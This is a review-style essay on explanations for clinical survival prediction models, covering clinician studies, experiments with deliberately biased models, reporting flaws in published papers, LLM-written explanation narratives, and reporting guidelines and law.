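Most documented requests from clinicians concern the individual patient. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study of cardiovascular professionals, participants liked bar charts of Shapley values, and many felt the charts matched their experience. Several did not understand the units at first. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." After a brief explanation, most called the chart intuitive. Participants also asked for normal ranges and a more dynamic view of repeated measurements.

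Clinicians' requests to see normal ranges and the course of past measurements both bear on survival explanations. Readers of ADHAM's contributions particularly need normal ranges, because even a normal heart rate adds to the hazard. DynSurvX suits clinicians who want to see how past measurements developed, while SurvSHAP(t) suits those who want to see contributions to future risk.

*Clinicians' Voice* (2024) summarises earlier interviews. In one study, ten clinicians valued importance scores for each covariate. In another, practitioners wanted to know what data a model was trained on and how recent the data were, which no covariate curve would show. They also worried about extra work and wanted more guidance on reading explanations.

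The physicians who inspected the readmission model found population-level curves awkward. They said it was hard to think about a whole cohort in terms of one measurement, because in practice they combine many measurements with the patient's history. This suggests that reviewing curves is a separate task from treating patients, though the curves may still be useful for finding faults.

The cancer clinicians who wanted to compare similar patients came closest to asking for subgroup explanations. They defined similarity by stage, treatment and other illnesses, whereas ADHAM learns its subgroups during training. None of these clinicians asked for a ranking of covariates within a learned subgroup, though nobody seems to have shown them one.

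### Understanding, trust and acceptance

Many studies measure whether clinicians like an explanation or feel that they understand it. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), clinicians and medical students rated several methods on whether they saved time, raised confidence, broadened perspective and increased trust, and a persuasive but wrong explanation could score well on all four.

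The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted a simple method that removes one input at a time more than they did Shapley values. The researchers attribute this mostly to a preference for text over charts, so the higher trust is weak evidence that the simple method's numbers are right.

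*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand Shapley values well enough without a spoken explanation. It also concludes that clinicians need both accuracy and explanations to trust a system.

Small surveys often report high trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining Shapley values with text from a language model increased their trust in heart rhythm predictions. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They rated example reports, so the survey does not show whether the reports would help them diagnose patients more accurately.

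Acceptance means that clinicians follow the advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* compared Shapley values, a decision tree and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how probabilities depend on each other. Ten clinicians used them to judge whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. In a thesis on the same study, Orlowska reports a compliance rate of 86%. This is a good result only if the clinicians mostly rejected the wrong advice, because they could have reached the same rate by following right and wrong advice equally often.

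### Correct decisions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the largest experiment here on whether explanations keep a bad model from misleading clinicians, though it concerned diagnosis rather than survival. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

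Each participant first assessed two patients unaided. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes this as a heat map of the X-ray areas the model had relied on. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

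Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives these results:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, participants who saw the heat map did 2.3 percentage points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped a little, but by much less than the 11.3-point loss. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, the researchers would have needed about 2,100 participants to raise the lower end of the interval to zero.

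With heat maps, the model raised accuracy by 4.4 points when it was sound and lowered it by 9.1 when it was biased. Roughly, then, it would raise accuracy on average only if biased predictions affected fewer than about a third of patients, or about a fifth without heat maps.

The participants may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. The researchers also suggested that images may be a poor way to explain a model and that text might work better. A Shapley chart would name the covariate, so a reader would see "age" instead of a bright patch over a bone. But age is a plausible reason to predict pneumonia, so a doctor might accept a large bar for it without asking whether it was too large.

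Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with predictions, and then with predictions and heat maps. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in sequence, practice may have contributed to both gains.

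The benefit may also depend on the reader's expertise. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians who were not experts in the task gained considerably from correct advice with an explanation. However, the physicians who gain most from correct advice may be the least able to recognise incorrect advice.

Showing doctors false explanations would test more directly whether they use an explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, did this in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the covariates. Doctors first chose an insulin dose unaided, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw the false explanation, without knowing that it was false. If doctors decided as well with false contributions as with true ones, the benefit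 would come from the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but researchers could use the same method for survival models.

None of these experiments on correct decisions used a time-to-event model. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied sonographers, say the role of explanations in clinical decisions is poorly understood in general. There is even less evidence on how explanations of survival curves affect those decisions.

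### Explanation or validation?

Advocates of explanations argue that doctors are responsible for their decisions and cannot safely act on advice they cannot question. Abgrall et al. (2024) make this case for intensive care and discuss whether there is a legal right to an explanation. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, argues that clinicians need interpretable recommendations before they will trust them in life-or-death situations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) write in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that explanations should in theory give physicians the context to reject unsafe advice.

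The opposing view is that hospitals should judge a system by whether it improves decisions and outcomes, and that explanations can make a bad system more convincing. Jabbour and colleagues also call for testing, writing that "it is essential to carefully test AI integration into clinical workflows" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, a 2026 review, adds that Shapley values and LIME rarely match how oncologists reason. Doctors may then judge a prediction by how familiar its explanation looks, and so reject correct predictions or accept wrong ones.

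The dispute is largely about whether clinicians can use an explanation to catch a model's errors, and the answer seems to depend on when they see the explanation. In the readmission study, two physicians who spent four hours with a developer found outdated clotting curves. In the diagnostic experiment, clinicians assessing individual patients could not compensate for a biased model, even when the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the image. Hegselmann and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that clinicians often lack the time to verify an explanation for each patient, and they favoured models that doctors could check once, before use.

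Validation on past patients would have missed the danger in the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. A randomised trial could measure the harm, but only after exposing some patients to it. For a survival model, a hospital could first have clinicians inspect the curves, then run a trial in which some doctors see only the predicted survival curve and others also see the contributions. A simulated version of that trial could include some deliberately wrong predictions to test whether the contributions help doctors reject them, without putting any patient at risk.

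## How published clinical models use explanations

Explanations are now routine in clinical prediction papers, but few researchers have tested them in use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of adults with sepsis. Sixty-four explained their models, most often with Shapley values and usually by ranking covariates over the whole cohort. Few studies linked an explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or clinicians' behaviour, and only three included a prospective evaluation.

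More studies explained their predictions than reported calibration or external validation. Thirty-eight studies reported calibration and 27 reported external validation, so at least 26 explained predictions without reporting whether the predicted risks matched the observed ones, and at least 37 explained a model without reporting a test on outside patients.

The top-ranked covariates, such as age, lactate and signs of organ failure, were often clinically plausible. But 69 of the 75 studies used versions of the MIMIC database, which comes from a single Boston hospital, so agreement between their rankings is weaker evidence than it seems. The review covers all types of model, and only two studies had long-term or survival-type mortality as their main outcome.

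### A diagnosis recorded after the clock has started

Bozhbanbayeva, Abilbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants*, trained DeepSurv on data from four centres in Kazakhstan. Of the 958 infants, 244 died. Shapley values attributed a large role to disseminated intravascular coagulation, a disorder in which widespread clotting uses up the blood's clotting factors. Doctors could have confirmed this recorded diagnosis at admission or at any later point in the stay, although the model counts survival time from birth.

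Suppose 100 infants are admitted without the disorder. Twenty develop it later, and 15 of them die. Of the other 80, 10 die. A model trained on the final records learns a 75% risk of death for infants with the disorder and 12.5% for those without. At admission, a doctor correctly enters "no" for all 100, and the model predicts a 12.5% risk for each infant, although 25 of them will die. In training, "no" meant that the infant never developed the disorder, but at admission it means only that the infant has not developed it yet.

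Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues warn that the high Shapley values reflect a disorder that develops during the stay, not its predictive strength at admission. They advise users of their online calculator to enter the diagnoses confirmed so far and rerun it when a diagnosis changes. This does not correct the prediction at admission, and it creates a problem for an infant diagnosed on day 10, because the curve starts at birth and the paper describes no adjustment for the ten days the infant has already survived.

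The calibration results may show the same problem. Among infants with a predicted risk of about 5% by day 7, the observed risk was about 28%. The researchers attribute such errors to complications that progress faster than the recorded markers. Deaths before a confirmed diagnosis could produce the same pattern. A model could avoid the problem by switching the covariate from "no" to "yes" on the day of diagnosis, but exact dates were unavailable for some diagnoses.

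### What one patient's plot supports

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable machine learning predicts survival of retroperitoneal liposarcoma*, trained a survival forest on 845 patients from an American cancer registry who had this rare cancer of fat tissue at the back of the abdomen. They used SurvSHAP(t) to explain the model's prediction for one man, who was over 65, divorced, and had had surgery for a poorly differentiated round-cell tumour. The tumour's grade and his age lowered his predicted survival, and the tumour's type raised it.

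The plot supports only the conclusion that grade and age pull this man's predicted curve below the forest's average curve. It does not show that round-cell tumours have a better prognosis. The researchers had grouped that type with mixed and unspecified tumours as "other", so the forest could not distinguish between them, and any contribution from tumour type applies to the whole category.

The researchers also ran SurvLIME on the same man and judged the two explanations consistent. Yet SurvLIME associated his sex and marital status with better survival, while the paper's Cox analysis associated them with worse survival, with hazard ratios of 1.18 for men and 1.32 for unmarried patients. The forest may have learned an interaction that reverses these effects for patients like him. The reversal could also come from how the analyst coded each covariate, because SurvLIME's results depend on that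 coding. One plot is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The paper gives no reason for choosing this man.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Development, Validation, and Deployment of a Time-Dependent Machine Learning Model*, predicted deaths within a year among intensive-care patients with heart failure. They trained a boosted-tree model on 5,748 patients and tested it on 3,212 later patients, with a C-index of 0.772. In their ranking of predictors across the cohort, the ratio of red cell distribution width (how much red blood cells vary in size) to albumin, a blood protein, came first, followed by a comorbidity index and two severity scores.

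The paper then explains the prediction for Patient 1593, who was drawn at random. According to SurvSHAP(t), the two severity scores raised this patient's predicted survival, and the red cell ratio and the ratio of urea to creatinine lowered it. SurvLIME instead identified chloride as harmful and blood pH as protective. A doctor who wanted to know what drove the prediction would get two different answers, though the paper presents them as distinct insights.

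Drawing a patient at random prevents researchers from picking one who makes the model look good. Disagreement this large between the two methods is probably not rare, because if it occurred in only one patient in 20, a single random draw would have had a 5% chance of finding it. Only a comparison across all 3,212 test patients would show how common it is.

SurvLIME draws its own survival curve beside the model's, and both teams also mistook a close match for evidence that the survival estimate was accurate. The match shows only that SurvLIME reproduced the model's prediction, which may be wrong for the patient.

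### Explaining a yes-or-no substitute

Some researchers explain a simpler model, then use the explanation to choose covariates for survival analyses. Nalela, Rao and Rao (2026), in *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*, started with 25,775 patients across 27 types of cancer. They trained a classifier to predict whether each patient was alive or dead at last follow-up and computed Shapley values for it. They then used the top covariates in Kaplan–Meier, Cox and boosted-tree survival analyses.

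The classifier does not account for how long each patient was observed. Of the four patients in the first section, Carla left the study alive on day 60 and Ben died on day 90. The classifier would count Carla as a survivor and Ben as a death, although Ben was observed alive for longer. A covariate that is common among patients with short follow-up can therefore look protective. The researchers also balanced the training data so that half the patients had died, which suits a classifier but changes the risk it predicts.

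Nalela and colleagues report that the Shapley values and the survival analyses agree on the strongest risk factors. The agreement is convincing for most of them, such as liver metastases, which had a hazard ratio of 1.81. It is less convincing for tumour mutational burden, the number of mutations in the tumour's DNA. The classifier ranked it among the most important covariates, and the paper lists it among those that raise mortality, but its hazard ratio in the Cox model was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.00. The ratio might be for a single mutation, or the effect might not be linear, but the reported hazard ratio does not support the claim that more mutations mean more deaths.

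### Missing scales and references

To interpret a Shapley value, the reader must know which model output it divides and which average it starts from. The main text of the newborn study gives neither. It also calls the model's output a risk score but places infants with scores above the median in the group with high predicted survival, so a positive contribution could mean either higher or lower predicted risk.

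The metastatic cancer paper has a similar conflict. In its methods section, the positive class is being alive, so a positive Shapley value should mean a better chance of being alive, but the captions describe the same values as effects on the risk of death. Readers who know that metastases are dangerous can work out the direction for those covariates, but not for covariates whose effects they do not already know.

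*Explainable AI–based prognostication of patients with resectable colorectal liver metastases* (Kumar, Drejian and colleagues, 2026) is an example of better reporting. Its supplement gives the type of explainer, the output and the reference data for each model. The researchers trained six models on 245 patients in Oslo and found the same four leading covariates in the Cox model and DeepSurv, including fitness for surgery and the number of metastases. They also warn that a covariate's importance is not evidence that it causes the outcome.

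A model whose explanation is completely reported can still predict poorly. On 88 patients from an earlier trial at the same hospital, the Cox model had a C-index of 0.59 and an integrated Brier score of 0.43, worse than the score of about 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at all times. DeepSurv ranked those patients about as well, with a C-index of 0.58, but its Brier score was 0.20. A clinician who saw only the C-indexes would not know that the Cox model's probabilities were far worse.

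### From a ranking to a treatment

The heart failure paper concludes that its calculator reveals "actionable pathophysiological insights" and suggests that a high red cell ratio should prompt doctors to tailor treatment, for example with albumin supplements or anti-inflammatory drugs. The ranking cannot support this advice, because low albumin may be only a sign of severe illness.

The causal reading is especially risky because albumin is the ratio's denominator. With a red cell distribution width of 16% and albumin of 2.5 g/dL, the ratio is 6.4. An infusion that raised albumin to 3.2 g/dL would lower the ratio to 5.0. If the model treats a lower ratio as safer, the predicted risk would fall even if the infusion did nothing for the patient. A doctor using the calculator to check whether treatment was working would then see an improvement that came only from the formula.

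Mazza and colleagues warn against causal readings of sepsis models too, for example of the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure.

### Turning contributions into text

Language models can turn a table of contributions into sentences. The master's thesis *Narrative-based Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Making* (Pan, 2025) did this for patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A survival forest, trained on 154 patients, 59 of whom had died, predicted each patient's median survival time. Pan computed SurvSHAP(t) contributions at that time and dropped those smaller than 0.01. Pan put the rest into a prompt with the patient's values and a description of each covariate, including its normal range where relevant.

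People may understand text more easily than plots. Pan cites an experiment on credit scoring in which participants summarised a model's decision correctly 83.8% of the time with a written story and 33.8% with a Shapley plot. But the text must also be correct. Pan compared five language models that ran on local computers, so that no patient data left the institution.

| Language model | Matches the contributions | Sound reasoning | Good narrative |
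|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yi-34B-Chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | No | Partly | Yes |
| Mixtral-8x7B | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | No | No | No |

Yi-34B-Chat and Qwen1.5-32B-Chat are the most worrying because they wrote well while misreporting the contributions. Yi, for example, got the direction of effects wrong, and a doctor without the numbers could not have noticed. The ratings are Pan's own judgement, and no wider group of readers has assessed the texts. Much stronger language models now exist, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would make such mistakes.

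Even the best model's sample text has problems. It lists six contributions, all negative, that add up to −0.275, but it does not give the average predicted survival, which a reader needs to see how the patient compares with others. Predicted survival is 50% by definition at a patient's predicted median survival time, so the average at that time is about 77% if the contributions left out of the text cancel. The prompt also told the language model not to judge the prediction's accuracy, yet the text discusses why the prediction of 1,661 days exceeded the actual survival of 1,359 days, which would be unknown for a living patient.

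The largest contribution in the sample comes from a calcium level of 4.89 mmol/L, which the text describes as a sign of bone damage and tumour activity. That is about twice the normal level and would be a medical emergency. The same number would be normal in milliequivalents per litre, another common unit. Pan omitted details to protect privacy, so the figure may not be the patient's own. If it is, the language model may have written a convincing medical explanation for a unit error.

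The prompt makes such stories more likely because it requires a "plausible, fluent, and correct story" and, where a contribution contradicts medical knowledge, an account of what the model learned from its data. The forest sometimes counted older age as favourable. Pan recognises this as a fault in the model, but a fluent text could present it as a pattern in the data. The method also leaves out covariates without a valid value, so a missing test can influence the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

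### What guidance and law ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, is a checklist that covers both regression and machine learning. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) summarise its recommendations in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. Researchers should report how they handled and divided the data, built and tuned the model, and measured discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness. They should also address fairness and code sharing. Zhang and colleagues think TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for judging risk of bias, focus on complete methods and give less guidance on checking explanations.

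Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues completed a TRIPOD+AI checklist for their study of newborns, but their main text does not make clear what the Shapley values measure.

Zhang, Xu and Smith propose three additional checks. Researchers would check that explanations make clinical sense for both the cohort and single patients. They would repeat the Shapley calculations, for example over 1,000 resampled datasets, and reject a model whose leading covariates keep changing rank. Finally, they would ask whether each influential covariate has a plausible causal role, ideally using a diagram of the assumed causes.

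These checks would catch some unstable explanations, but the model of newborn deaths would probably pass all three. A severe clotting disorder is a plausible cause of death, and it would rank high in every resample because every resample contains the same late diagnoses. To find that fault, researchers would have to compare the time staff recorded each covariate with the time of prediction.

According to Pan, the EU's AI Act treats AI systems in healthcare as high-risk and requires them to demonstrate transparency, accountability, robustness and human oversight. Pan also describes the EU's data protection regulation as creating a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, though that right may not cover a risk estimate that a doctor weighs along with other information. As Pan describes them, neither law specifies the scale, reference or time point that an explanation of a survival curve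 should state.

### Calculators without a record of use

Published clinical models often come with an online calculator. The calculator for newborns returns a survival curve over 100 days, with separate estimates for days 7 and 28. The heart failure calculator takes 24 values and returns survival probabilities for any time up to a year after discharge, but a caption in the paper describes its result as the risk of dying in hospital, so a doctor who relied on the caption would apply the number to the wrong period.

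Both papers include explanations in the article, but their descriptions of the calculators mention only predictions. Zhang, Xu and Smith describe a tool that adds Shapley charts to individual estimates of the risk of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, though it predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Neither survival paper reports how many clinicians use its calculator, how accurate the predictions have been in use, or whether they have changed anyone's decisions.

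A hospital could start by logging each entry in the newborn calculator with its date, so that researchers could compare the risk shown at admission with the later outcome. For infants with no clotting disorder at admission, this comparison would show whether the model underestimates their risk, as its training data suggest it might.
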